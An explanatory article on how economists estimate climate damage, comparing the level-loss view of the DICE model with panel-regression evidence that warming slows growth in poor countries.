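# Gradual Climate Change and Long-Run Economic Growth: What the Damage Estimates Show

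## Lower income or slower growth: what the question means

The economics of climate change studies how warming changes what people produce, earn and lose. Heat makes workers less productive, drought cuts harvests, and storms and rising seas destroy buildings and wear out roads sooner. Other effects come through markets, as when low water on a river holds up freight or insurers raise their premiums. There are gains too. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, lists lower heating needs, fewer deaths from cold and, in good conditions, better yields of some crops from the extra carbon dioxide. Economists have tried to estimate the total since the early 1990s, and their figures for the cost to the world economy by 2100 run from about 2% of output to more than 50%.

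Part of that spread comes from different assumptions about how hot the world will get. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over whether warming makes the economy smaller than it would otherwise have been or makes it grow more slowly.

### How much warming

Warming here means the rise in average global surface temperature above its 1850–1900 average, the usual stand-in for the pre-industrial climate. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47°C for January to September 2026. A strong El Niño, a recurring release of heat from the Pacific Ocean, is pushing temperatures up further. Single years vary for reasons like this, so UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, judges warming by averages over decades. It put warming so far at around 1.4°C in a September 2026 report, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next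 few years'* (2026).

The standard official reference for warming by 2100 is UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares what governments are doing about emissions with what their climate targets require. The October 2026 edition projects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's September report had put current policies 0.2°C lower, at 2.6°C. On the most ambitious path still open, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then decline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition to 2.8°C in the 2025 edition, though PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the drop to new methods.

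Many damage studies use a scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor SSP5-8.5, in which fossil fuel use keeps growing for most of the century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific assessment body, has a central estimate of about 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century under SSP5-8.5. Losses estimated under these scenarios are not forecasts for a world heading to 2.8°C. If damage rises with the square of warming, as some models assume, 4.4°C would cause about two and a half times as much damage as 2.8°C.

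### How economists estimate the loss

To estimate what climate change costs an economy, researchers compare the economy in a warming world with the same economy in a world that stopped warming, rather than adding up the bills from floods and heatwaves. Economists measure most projected losses against this counterfactual baseline, the path output would follow without further warming. A "20% loss in 2100" therefore means an economy 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been in 2100. It doesn't mean that people will be 20% poorer than they are now, and with ordinary growth they would be much richer.

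A damage function is a formula that converts an amount of warming into a percentage loss of output. It is usually part of an integrated assessment model, which combines an economy, its emissions and the climate. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, describe the four usual parts of these models. The first projects population, economic growth and emissions. A climate module converts the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. A damage module estimates the monetary value of the consequences, and a discounting module converts future losses into a present value, giving less weight to later losses.

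The best-known model of this type is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992. Nordhaus took a standard growth model, in which households divide their income between consumption and investment, and added five equations for the carbon cycle and the greenhouse effect (Bilal and Stock, 2025, *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*). Production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and the higher temperature lowers productivity. In that first version, each degree of warming lowered productivity by less than 1%.

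These models also yield the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers run a model once with projected emissions and again with a small pulse added in a single year, then divide the difference in discounted damage by the size of the pulse. Nordhaus's 1992 estimate rises from $5 a tonne to $20 by 2100. Bilal and Stock cite a survey of recent estimates that range from $100 to $240, and some newer estimates exceed $1,000.

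Economists estimate the damage function in two main ways. One adds up separate estimates for farming, energy, coasts, health and other areas. The other estimates the effect on total output directly with a panel regression, a statistical comparison of many countries or regions over many years. The regression uses temperature shocks, which are departures of temperature from its expected path. If output tends to dip in countries having an unusually hot year, and other explanations have been ruled out, the dip measures the effect of heat on output. Bilal and Stock report that a temporary rise of 1°C in a country's temperature typically lowers its output by 1 to 3% within a year or two.

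A hot year differs from a hot century, however, because people respond to a lasting change with adaptation, meaning changes in behaviour, equipment, crops, technology or location that reduce the harm from a given climate. Year-to-year data reflect an office turning up the air conditioning it already owns, but mostly not an office installing air conditioning because summers have become permanently hotter.

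### Level, growth and persistent effects

Suppose a country warms by one degree and stays there. Under a level effect, output drops some percentage below the baseline and then grows at its old rate, so the percentage gap stays the same. Under a growth effect, output grows more slowly for as long as the extra degree lasts, and each year's shortfall compounds on the one before. A persistent effect lies between the two. Growth is slower for some years or decades and then returns to normal, so the percentage loss ends up larger than the first year's but eventually stops widening.

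In symbols, let *Y\** be baseline output, *T* the warming, and *D* the damage function. A level effect gives

*Y* = *Y\** × (1 − *D*(*T*)).

With a growth effect, warming takes an amount γ*T* off the yearly growth rate, and after *t* years at constant warming

*Y* ≈ *Y\** × e^(−γ*Tt*).

The second formula includes time, unlike the first. With a persistent effect, γ fades towards zero in the years after the warming, and the ratio of *Y* to *Y\** settles at a fixed number below one.

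In principle, a single hot year can help distinguish a level effect from a growth effect, as Kopits and colleagues explain. If heat has only a level effect, output falls in the hot year and catches up once the temperature returns to normal. If heat has a growth effect, growth returns to its old rate after the hot year, but output stays permanently below its old path. Much of the empirical dispute is about how far and how fast output returns to that path.

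Whether warming is assumed to lower income or slow its growth greatly affects the results. Bilal and Stock describe a 2015 exercise in which Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz fed one set of published estimates of how temperature affects output into an integrated assessment model in two ways. Treated as a growth effect, the estimates implied a social cost of carbon of $220 a tonne, with losses in 2100 of 10 to 40% across countries at 4.5°C of warming. Treated as a level effect, they implied a social cost of carbon of $33 a tonne.

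### The same losses counted in years

Percentages of a distant income are hard to picture, and it helps to turn them into time. Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year, roughly the long-run pace of rich countries. After 75 years it is 1.02^75, or about 4.4 times its 2025 level. Now take away 10%. Income in 2100 is about 4.0 times the 2025 level, which the baseline reached some years earlier. The delay is

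−ln(1 − loss) / ln(1 + growth rate) = 0.105 / 0.0198 ≈ 5.3 years.

People in 2100 have the income they would otherwise have had in late 2094, a delay of 5.3 years. If the loss stays at 10%, the delay is the same in 2200 and 2500.

The loss from a small cut in the growth rate grows over time. If growth falls from 2% to 1.9% a year, the loss after 75 years is about 7%, less than in the first case. It passes 10% after about 107 years and reaches about 39% after 500 years.

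| Effect of warming | After 75 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% level loss | 10% (5.3 years behind) | 10% (5.3 years) | 10% (5.3 years) |
| Growth 0.1 points lower for 75 years, then normal | 7% (3.7 years) | 7% (3.7 years) | 7% (3.7 years) |
| Growth 0.1 points lower throughout | 7% (3.7 years) | 18% (9.9 years) | 39% (24.8 years) |

Applied to the published range, the same formula gives a delay of about one year for a 2% loss and 35 years for a 50% loss, assuming 2% annual growth. Even with the 50% loss, income in 2100 would be about 2.2 times today's. But if baseline growth were only 1% a year, income would slightly more than double by 2100 without climate damage, and a 50% loss would erase nearly all of that gain.

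Because warming is gradual, both level effects and growth effects slow growth while the temperature is rising. For example, a level loss that builds from nothing to 10% over 75 years lowers average growth over those years from 2% to about 1.86%. Once the temperature stops rising, the loss from a level effect stops increasing, but the loss from a growth effect keeps increasing every year until the planet cools.

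### Gradual and abrupt change

Gradual climate change is warming that builds up over decades roughly in step with total emissions, along with the sea-level rise and shifts in weather that go with it. Every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Gradual change includes floods and heatwaves that warming makes more frequent, because their odds shift slowly even though the events themselves can be sudden.

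The cost of warming depends partly on its pace. Science Media Center Germany's fact sheet separates the lasting costs of a given climate, such as extra cooling, from the costs of moving from one climate to another, such as relocating a port. Fast warming forces owners to scrap equipment and buildings before they wear out, while slow warming lets them replace these on the normal schedule and in suitable places.

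The IPCC uses "abrupt change" to mean a large shift in part of the climate system that takes a few decades or less and then lasts. It may happen when the system crosses a tipping point, a threshold past which the change sustains itself and is hard to reverse. According to UNEP, each further fraction of a degree of warming raises the risk of irreversible change in systems including ice sheets, permafrost carbon, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Most damage estimates use historical data from a period without such shifts, so the published figures mainly cover gradual warming.

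### What output leaves out

Output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the market value of what an economy produces. It hardly changes when a retired person dies in a heatwave, and does not change when a species that was never sold disappears. Some spending that only repairs or prevents harm, such as rebuilding a flooded town, counts as output.

Kopits and colleagues show how much this can matter. Starting from studies of GDP, they estimate a social cost of carbon of $10 to $65 a tonne for emissions in 2030, counting only harm to the United States. Adding deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99. That still leaves out deaths from many other kinds of extreme weather and most of the damage to ecosystems. So a finding that warming barely slows growth does not show that warming does little harm. Output is nonetheless the right place to begin for a question about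 long-run economic progress, because the rival estimates measure it and it pays for most of the rest, including medicine and research.

### What "materially slow" could mean

"Slower growth" can mean several things, and people who disagree about climate and growth are sometimes using different meanings. It could mean a delay, with the world reaching each level of income some years later than it otherwise would. Any loss in the level of income causes such a delay, so on this reading the only question is how many years. It could mean that the growth rate is noticeably lower for a century or so, while warming continues and economies adjust, and then returns to normal. Or it could mean that the growth rate is permanently lower, in which case the loss eventually exceeds any fixed percentage of income.

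The claim that warming permanently slows growth needs the strongest evidence. In standard growth theory, income per person keeps rising in the long run because the technology frontier, meaning the most advanced techniques in use anywhere, keeps advancing. A hot country can fall further behind the frontier and still eventually grow as fast as the frontier does. For warming to slow world growth permanently, it would have to slow the frontier's advance or destroy capital and skills faster than people replace them, year after year.

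Economists in the DICE tradition hold that incomes will grow to several times today's level and that warming will reduce them by a modest percentage. A second group, working from panel regressions, holds that heat slows growth itself, so losses accumulate for as long as the world stays warm. Some recent research finds that a rise in global temperature does far more harm than the same rise in a single country, which would mean that most earlier estimates are too low. Other studies find that growth slows for a while and then recovers. Kopits and colleagues applied common assumptions to several studies with such persistent effects and found that the United States would lose between 0.4 and 3.4% of GDP in 2100. Sceptics doubt that a few decades of weather data can settle the matter. Some who accept that gradual warming has a small cost think abrupt change is the serious danger to long-run growth.

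## The case that warming costs a small share of a much larger income

The view that warming will take a few per cent off a much larger income rests mostly on the DICE model. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the current version, DICE-2023. The model projects warming of 3.6°C in 2100 and an annual loss of 4.4% of output if governments keep their 2023 climate policies indefinitely. In the 2023 working paper of the same title, world output rises from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, in 2019 dollars. The model's population reaches about 10.5 billion by then, so income per person grows about 4.6-fold, or 1.8% a year. At that rate, a 4.4% loss equals two and a half years of growth.

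Barrage and Nordhaus think the loss from warming is well worth reducing, though it is small next to a century of growth. In DICE-2023, the policy with the best balance of costs and benefits holds warming to 2.6°C in 2100, with a worldwide carbon price that reaches $115 a tonne in 2050. They value the gain from this policy at about $120 trillion, a little less than one year of world output. Some writers on the long-term future, including John Halstead, make the same comparison between the loss and growth.

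### How DICE works

DICE treats the world as one economy and moves forward in five-year steps. In each step, output is

*Q* = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

where *K* is the stock of capital, *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity, a measure of how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. Λ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share lost to climate damage. Barrage and Nordhaus fix the paths of population and productivity in advance. Population levels off towards 10.8 billion, and productivity grows by about 1.7% a year at first and more slowly later. Nothing that happens to the climate can alter either path.

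In the model, every $1,000 of output in 2020 produces about 0.29 tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide, and this ratio falls by 1.5% a year at first. The model then adds emissions from land use and other greenhouse gases and subtracts the emissions that climate policy prevents, which are only about 5% at the start.

The emissions accumulate in the air, and the oceans and land absorb less of each new tonne as the total already emitted grows. In the comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, about 30% of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air a century later, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. The carbon module in DICE matches these results well for small releases but poorly for very large ones. Temperature rises with the logarithm of the concentration of carbon dioxide, so each doubling eventually adds 3°C. Part of that warming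 arrives within a few years, and the rest takes centuries because the deep ocean heats slowly.

Damage takes a share Ω of output, and people divide the rest between consumption and investment. In DICE, damage in one year affects later years only through investment. A poorer world saves less, so it has less capital afterwards. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol 2024) gives the long-run formula. If people save a constant share of income and capital earns 30% of output, as in DICE, output ends up proportional to (1 − Ω) raised to the power 1/0.7. A lasting damage of 10% therefore lowers output by about 14% once the capital stock has adjusted.

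Once Ω stops rising, the gap between income with and without warming stops widening, because growth in DICE depends on *A* and *L*, which warming does not affect. DICE would therefore produce a level effect even with a much larger Ω, provided that Ω eventually levelled off. Because this result is built into the model, its projections are not evidence that warming leaves long-run growth unchanged.

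### The damage function

In DICE-2023 the damage function is

Ω = 0.003467 × *T*²

where *T* is warming since 1765, a slightly earlier starting point than the usual 1850–1900. At three levels of warming it gives:

- 2°C: 0.003467 × 4 = 1.4% of output
- 3°C: 0.003467 × 9 = 3.1%
- 4.5°C: 0.003467 × 20.25 = 7.0%

At the 2.8°C that UNEP projects under current policies, the loss is 2.7%.

The coefficient comes from three figures for the loss at 3°C of warming. A review of published studies gives 1.62%. A study of tipping points by Simon Dietz and colleagues adds 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus then add 0.5% on their own judgement, for harms that nobody has measured reliably. The sum is 3.12%, and dividing by 3² gives 0.003467. About half of the total therefore comes from the review of published studies. The coefficient is almost twice the one in the 2016 version of the model.

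The formula's only input is temperature, so two worlds at 3°C lose the same share of output even if one warmed twice as fast, or has been that hot for a century longer and has higher seas as a result. Dollar damage rises in proportion to income, so a world six times richer loses six times as many dollars at the same temperature. FUND and PAGE, the two models that US agencies have used alongside DICE, are more flexible. According to EPRI, a US energy research institute, damage in both models responds to income, population and technology.

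Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to the formula at high temperatures. They calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4°C because there is very little evidence beyond that, so the 7% figure for 4.5°C is outside the calibrated range. The formula's smooth curve also does not include sudden thresholds.

### Adding up the sectors

Many of the studies behind such a total use a method economists call enumeration. For each part of the economy, a researcher estimates the physical effect of some amount of warming after likely adaptation, measured in tonnes of grain, hours of work, deaths or kilometres of sea wall. The researcher then multiplies each quantity by a price or, where no market exists, by an estimate of what people would pay, and adds up the results.

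Adding up damages sector by sector ignores how sectors affect one another. Scarcer water hurts farming, for example, and higher food prices change what people buy. To capture these effects, some newer studies feed the physical effects of warming into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates many linked markets and lets prices adjust. If land becomes less productive, farmers in the model use more fertiliser and labour, which offsets part of the loss. Because these models are built on national accounts, they usually miss harm to health and nature that doesn't appear as spending.

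Tol compares nine bottom-up and equilibrium studies at 2.5°C of warming. No study covers every sector, so Tol fills each gap with the average from the studies that cover that sector. The averages, as a share of world income, are as follows.

| Sector | Average loss at 2.5°C |
|---|---|
| Other markets, mainly heat lowering labour productivity | 0.64% |
| Health | 0.48% |
| Less pleasant climate | 0.33% |
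| Coasts (defences, lost dry land and wetland) | 0.27% |
| Farming | 0.23% |
| Catastrophes | 0.21% |
| Ecosystems | 0.20% |
| Settlements | 0.17% |
| Energy | 0.12% |
| Water, tourism, air pollution, migration and forestry | 0.34% |
| Changes in how people use their time | 0.29% gain |
| Total | 2.7% |

Before Tol filled the gaps, the same nine studies averaged 1.6%. Filling them raised the total by 72%, and Tol accepts that the published totals therefore look too low.

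The individual entries are much less settled than the total. Estimates for farming run from zero to 0.75%, and those for health from 0.01% to 1.21%. Only two of the nine studies estimated the largest item, the effect of heat on work (0.30% and 0.99%), and Tol fills in the other seven with an average. For each of four other items (the pleasantness of the climate, settlements, air pollution and time use), the same figure appears for all nine studies, so at most one study estimated it. The US National Academies also concluded in 2017 that much of the research behind the models used for the social cost of carbon "is dated" (quoted in Greenstone 2023, *Global and Local Climate Damages*). More recent work covers more impacts. In *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, van der Wijst, Bosello and colleagues (2023) put new damage functions into three models,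 but they still describe the set of impacts as incomplete.

### Why reviews of the same studies disagree

Several teams have pooled the published estimates by meta-analysis, fitting one statistical relationship to the results of many studies. Their damage estimates for 3°C of warming range from just over 1% of output to more than 12%, even though they draw on much the same literature.

The low end comes from a 2017 survey by William Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat, which supplied the damage estimate for DICE-2016. They gave less weight to older studies, to studies that repeated earlier estimates, and to methods they considered uninformative. Barrage and Nordhaus report the survey's result as a 1.2% loss at 3°C. Adding later studies raised the figure to the 1.6% used in DICE-2023.

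In the same year, Howard and Sterner's *Few and Not So Far Between* (2017) reached a figure several times higher. Their main criticism of earlier reviews was double counting. Modellers often update their own estimates or borrow one another's, and the reviews treated each version as new evidence. Of the 13 studies in a regression Nordhaus published in 2013, five were his own and four came from the other two leading modellers. Howard and Sterner cut their list to 26 estimates from 20 studies, and the average loss rose from 6.3% to 9.5%. They then regressed damage on temperature squared, with separate terms for whether a study covered only market losses, included catastrophes, or let warming affect productivity. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about the sample and procedures, but treat a 9% loss at 3°C as a fair middle value from this work. Using it as an alternative in DICE roughly doubles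 the social cost of carbon for 2020, from $66 to $124 a tonne.

Tol's review combines 69 estimates from 39 studies. It gives each study equal weight, fits a set of curves and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit better. The 13 estimates at 2.5°C have a mean loss of 1.7% of income. The averaged curve gives a loss of 1.4% at that temperature and about 1.9% at 3°C. The uncertainty is wide and skewed towards losses. At 3°C, the range within two standard deviations of the curve runs from a gain of about 4% to a loss of about 11%. Tol concludes that a century of climate change would cost no more than a decade of growth. A decade is a generous upper limit, since a 10% loss takes only about five years to make up at 2% growth.

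Tol also says that Howard and Sterner misread some papers and counted some estimates twice, a charge similar to the one they had made against others. They disagree more deeply about panel regressions. Tol separates studies of weather shocks from studies of climate because he thinks it is a mistake to combine level effects and growth effects in one regression. Howard and Sterner pool both kinds of study and control for the difference.

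That choice matters a great deal in their update, Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, which uses 105 estimates from 38 studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In slides with the same title, Howard and Sterner (2026) print the fitted equation, with the loss *D* in per cent of GDP:

*D* = 0.622 × *T*^1.5 + 1.775 × *C* × *T*^1.5 + 1.997 × *G* × *T*

*C* is 1 if the estimate includes catastrophic damage and 0 if not, and *G* does the same for growth effects. At 3°C the first term gives a loss of 3.2%, the catastrophe term adds 9.2 points and the growth term adds 6.0, so the loss ranges from 3.2% to 18.5% depending on *C* and *G*. The single best estimate weights the catastrophe and growth terms by the probability that each belongs in the total, about 60% in both cases, using figures from Frances Moore and colleagues. That gives a loss of 12.6%, or 7.1% if the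 catastrophe term is replaced with the narrower tipping-point estimate that DICE uses.

| Review | Evidence | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017 | Survey with lower weights for older and repeated estimates | 1.2% |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024 | The same survey, updated | 1.6%, or 3.1% with allowances |
| Tol, 2024 | 69 estimates from 39 studies, several curves averaged | about 1.9% |
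| Howard and Sterner, 2017 | 26 estimates from 20 studies, duplicates removed | about 9% |
| Howard and Sterner, 2025 | 105 estimates from 38 studies, controls for method | 3.2% without growth effects or catastrophe; best estimate 7.1–12.6% |

Without growth effects and catastrophes, the newest reviews give fairly close estimates of 1.6%, 1.9% and 3.2%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the catastrophe and growth terms, which are both estimated imprecisely. The catastrophe coefficient of 1.775 has a standard error of 1.858, so it could easily be zero. The growth coefficient is only marginally significant, and it falls by about half when Howard and Sterner replace a prominent study by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* retracted. Howard and Sterner do not think this changes the overall conclusion. Howard and Al McGartland report in The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still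 Agree on Climate Change* that the central estimate without the retracted study is still a 7% loss at 3°C.

Damage estimates depend on which studies are pooled as well as on the statistics. In *Between Two Worlds* (2022), Howard and Sterner merged their 2017 data with Nordhaus and Moffat's, applied Nordhaus's own quality weights, and estimated damages of 7 to 10%. They attribute the gap between the original estimates partly to method and partly to subjective decisions about which studies to look for, keep and trust, and they found no way to settle the last of these.

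Even by their higher figures, the loss this century is much smaller than the expected growth in income. A loss of 12.6% equals about seven years of growth at 2% a year. The loss would be larger after 2100 if part of it came from slower economic growth.

### Objections and replies

Everyone in this debate agrees that the totals leave out some effects. Barrage and Nordhaus say that the studies they survey generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest, and they add 0.5% on judgement to cover such gaps. Tol is less worried, arguing that the true cost can be far higher only if the missing effects are harmful and 40 years of research has overlooked the most important ones. The first condition seems reasonable, given what happened when Tol filled the gaps in the sector table. The second is harder to judge, because that method can only fill gaps for effects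 that at least one study has already estimated, and some effects, such as social unrest, have no row in the table.

Robert Pindyck raised a more basic objection in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He argued that damage functions have no theoretical or empirical foundation, that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, and that the models provide no information about the likelihood of catastrophe. In his view, the models therefore create a false impression of precision.

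The social cost of carbon does depend heavily on the discount rate. In DICE-2023, the 2020 figure is $32 a tonne at a 5% rate and $485 at 1%. But the rate has little effect on how large the losses will be, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to a question about growth. On damage, Barrage and Nordhaus can point to a coefficient now based on a survey of studies, with a separate allowance for tipping points, and to agreement with other models once the discount rate is the same. At 2%, DICE gives $176 a tonne. The GIVE model, which Rennert and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, gives $185 at a similar rate.

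Pindyck's criticism still applies to the shape of the damage curve. When Tol fitted formulas to the published estimates, a straight line, a quadratic and several others fit almost equally well, and none received more than about a fifth of the total weight. Tol's straight line gives a larger loss than the quadratic at 3°C (2.4% against 1.5%) and a smaller one at 6°C (4.7% against 6.1%). Howard and Sterner settle on damages that rise with warming to the power of 1.5. The choice of formula changes the estimated loss by about a percentage point near 3°C and largely determines it at much higher warming.

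Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor, in *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022), object to weighing marginal costs against marginal benefits. They think this approach suits small adjustments to a stable economy but handles extreme risk, innovation and the distribution of losses badly. Barrage and Nordhaus concede some of this. They list the fixed path of technology among their model's open problems, because innovation clearly responds to prices and regulation, but they say nobody yet understands the response well enough to model it. In general, they argue that a model should be only as detailed as its question requires, and that a simple one shows the trade-off between consumption now and later most clearly.

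DICE results partly support the critics on risk. In the model, holding warming below 2°C as a precaution yields a gain of $107 trillion, against $120 trillion for the cost–benefit optimum. The difference is about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption, a low price for insurance against harms that the damage function may be missing.

DICE treats the world as one economy, so it does not show how losses differ between countries, and this is a real weakness. Across the 19 studies with regional results, Tol finds that a country with ten times another's income loses about four percentage points less of its GDP, and that a country 10°C hotter loses nearly four points more. Most countries therefore lose a larger share than the world average, which is weighted by GDP and so mostly reflects a few rich economies. A small global percentage can include large losses in poor, hot places. The same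 pattern suggests that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. DICE makes no allowance for that, so its defenders can argue that it may overstate future losses.

In a paper whose abstract MacroBusiness reprinted in *Dr Keen* (2020), the economist Steve Keen criticizes the damage estimates for, among other things, assuming that about 90% of GDP is safe from climate change because it happens indoors. This is a fair criticism of early estimates, but later ones count the effect of heat on work. That effect is the largest single item in Tol's table, though few of the studies in the table measured it. Some equilibrium models may overstate it, since they take their labour losses from a study that holds air conditioning constant.

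Keen also argues that surveys of experts diluted scientists' severe warnings with economists' optimism. That may be true of particular surveys, but surveys do not lower the pooled damage estimates, because they are the most pessimistic of the four kinds of study that Tol compares. The two most recent surveys estimate a loss of around 9% at 3°C of warming.

Keen's remaining objection, and the hardest to answer, is to studies that compare hot and cold places today and treat the difference in income as the effect of warming. Tol includes such studies but acknowledges that they work only if differences between places are a valid guide to changes over time. People in hot places have already adapted, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how they will. But hot and cold countries differ in many other ways, and moving the whole planet to a new climate may not resemble moving from Oslo to Madrid.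 These comparisons belong to the most optimistic group of studies in Tol's review, so anyone who rejects them should expect a loss somewhat above Tol's average. The bottom-up totals would still hold, because they do not depend on the comparison in the same way.

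## The case that warming slows growth year after year

Hot countries are mostly poorer than cold ones. *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012) estimates that in 2000, income per person was about 8% lower for each additional degree of average temperature. That figure mixes the effect of heat with the effects of institutions, colonial history and other factors, which is why Keen criticizes comparisons between places. The paper avoids this problem by comparing each country's growth in hotter and cooler years. In poor countries, growth was more than a percentage point lower for each additional degree.

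If a permanently hotter climate reduced growth every year by as much as a single hot year does, the losses by 2100 would be far larger than the few per cent in DICE. The main dispute is whether the effect of one hot year is a good guide to the effect of a century of higher temperatures.

### Weather as an experiment

The panel regression behind these results has a simple core:

*g*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + ρ*T*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

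Here *g* is growth in output per person in country *i* in year *t*, *T* is the country's average temperature that year, and *e* is the part of growth the equation doesn't explain. Researchers want to know ρ, the change in growth associated with one extra degree.

The country effect *a* is a separate constant for each country that removes whatever stays the same there throughout the period, such as geography, a colonial past or chronically low growth. The year effect *b* removes whatever happened to every country at once, such as a world recession or a jump in oil prices. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, also let each country's growth follow its own slow curve over time. Without that step, the regression could attribute China's long boom to the warming of the same decades.

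This leaves each country's departures from its own usual path in growth and temperature. Whether a year is half a degree warmer than usual is a matter of chance, so warm and cool years are assigned much as they would be in a randomized experiment. Burke and colleagues describe the ideal test as taking two identical countries and warming one of them. The regression approximates this by comparing each country's warm years with its own cool years.

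These estimates rely on small temperature changes. In Dell and colleagues' data, a country's hottest and coldest years differ by 2.2°C on average. Once they remove what countries in the same region had in common each year, fewer than 2% of the remaining deviations from a country's average exceed 1°C. An estimate "per degree" therefore mostly scales up the effect of smaller shocks. Removing the shared changes also removes any harm that a hot year does to all countries together.

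### Telling a growth effect from a level effect

Slower growth in a hot year could be either a level effect or a growth effect, and we can distinguish them only by looking at growth in the following years.

Dell and colleagues combine the two possibilities in one equation, where *T* is the departure from usual temperature:

growth in year *t* = usual growth + (β + γ) × *T*ₜ − β × *T*ₜ₋₁

β is the level effect and γ the growth effect. In the hot year, only their sum shows up in growth. A year later, the level effect returns with the opposite sign and the growth effect does not. Adding the coefficients on this year's temperature and last year's cancels β and leaves γ. Harm may take longer than a year to appear or to reverse, so researchers include more past years, called lags, and add up all the coefficients. A sum near zero points to a level effect.

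### Poor countries in hot years

Dell and colleagues estimated how temperature affected economic growth in 125 countries between 1950 and 2003. In countries that began with below-median income, a year 1°C hotter than usual lowered growth by 1.39 percentage points. In richer countries, the estimate was a gain of 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The loss in poor countries did not reverse. The coefficients summed to −1.10 with one lag, −1.24 with five and −1.17 with ten. This pattern looks more like a growth effect than a level effect. But when the regression also includes rainfall, the ten-lag sum shrinks to −0.86 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Dell and colleagues accept that the case for a lasting effect on growth depends on the exact choice of variables and controls.

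They also tried a test that relies less on single years. Tunisia, Zambia and Botswana have warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1980s, while Laos, Kenya and Nigeria have hardly warmed. Comparing 1970–1985 with 1986–2000, they found that poor countries with an extra degree of warming grew about 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly. This test comes closer to measuring the effect of gradual warming, since the temperature changes lasted for years. But it has only one observation per country, and the result loses statistical significance once they allow for differences between regions.

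One of their own calculations counts against the effect being permanent. At 1.3 points a year, a one-degree difference between countries would produce the whole 8% income gap per degree in only seven years. Hot countries have been hot for much longer, so something must have offset most of the yearly loss, whether adaptation, borrowed technology or other forces that pull poor countries' incomes back up.

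### The curve that peaks at 13°C

Burke and colleagues suspected that the flat result for rich countries came from fitting a straight line. In studies of workers and crops, output falls steeply above thresholds somewhere between 20 and 30°C. A country's annual average temperature combines many mild hours with a few very hot ones, so they expected the sharp drop to appear in national data as a smooth, hump-shaped curve that peaks below those thresholds.

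They fitted a curve to 6,584 yearly observations from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010:

growth = 0.0127 × *T* − 0.0005 × *T*² + controls

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at the first coefficient divided by twice the second, which is 13.06°C with the unrounded coefficients. One country's weather can be used to estimate only the slope near its usual temperature, so the full curve comes from joining the slopes of many countries. Cold countries grow faster in warm years, and hot countries grow more slowly.

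The curve also explains the earlier result. Rich countries lie on both sides of the peak, so a straight line fitted to them is nearly flat. Most poor countries lie on the downward side.

Burke and colleagues also conclude that rich and poor countries seem to respond alike at the same temperature, and that the curve relating temperature to growth was almost the same in 1960–1989 as in 1990–2010. Both findings weaken the hope that growth itself makes countries less vulnerable. The evidence for the first is thin because few rich countries are hot, and the paper's estimate for those countries is only marginally significant.

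Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) estimated a curve relating temperature to economic growth. To project losses, they used it to adjust each country's baseline growth rate for the temperature expected in every future year. Under RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario, world output per person in 2100 is 23% lower than it would be without further warming, a loss equal to about 13 years of growth at 2% a year. By the same comparison, average income is 75% lower in the poorest 40% of countries and slightly higher in the richest 20%. If baseline growth is fast, 5% of countries are poorer in 2100 than they are today. If it is slow, 43% are.

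Under this method, losses rise roughly in proportion to warming, not with its square. At the 2.8°C that UNEP projects under current policies, the loss would therefore be a little over half as large, perhaps 13%. That is still several times the DICE estimate of 2.7%.

The 23% loss is one of four estimates in the paper by Burke and colleagues. Using separate curves for rich and poor countries lowers the loss to 15%, adding five lags raises it to 74%, and doing both gives 50%. The 23% estimate also comes with a 29% chance that warming raises world output. Burke and colleagues report that the curve does not depend on unusual observations, but later work disputes this.

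### One hot country and one cold one

The large figures come from compounding, as two imaginary countries show. Their average temperatures are 25°C and 5°C, and each warms by 1°C and stays there. On Burke and colleagues' main curve, the extra degree takes about 1.16 points off the hot country's yearly growth and adds 0.78 to the cold country's. With five lags, it lowers growth in both, by 0.85 points in the hot country and 0.47 in the cold one. The table gives income relative to the baseline if those changes in growth last.

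| Years at 1°C warmer | Hot country, main curve | Cold country, main curve | Hot country, five lags | Cold country, five lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
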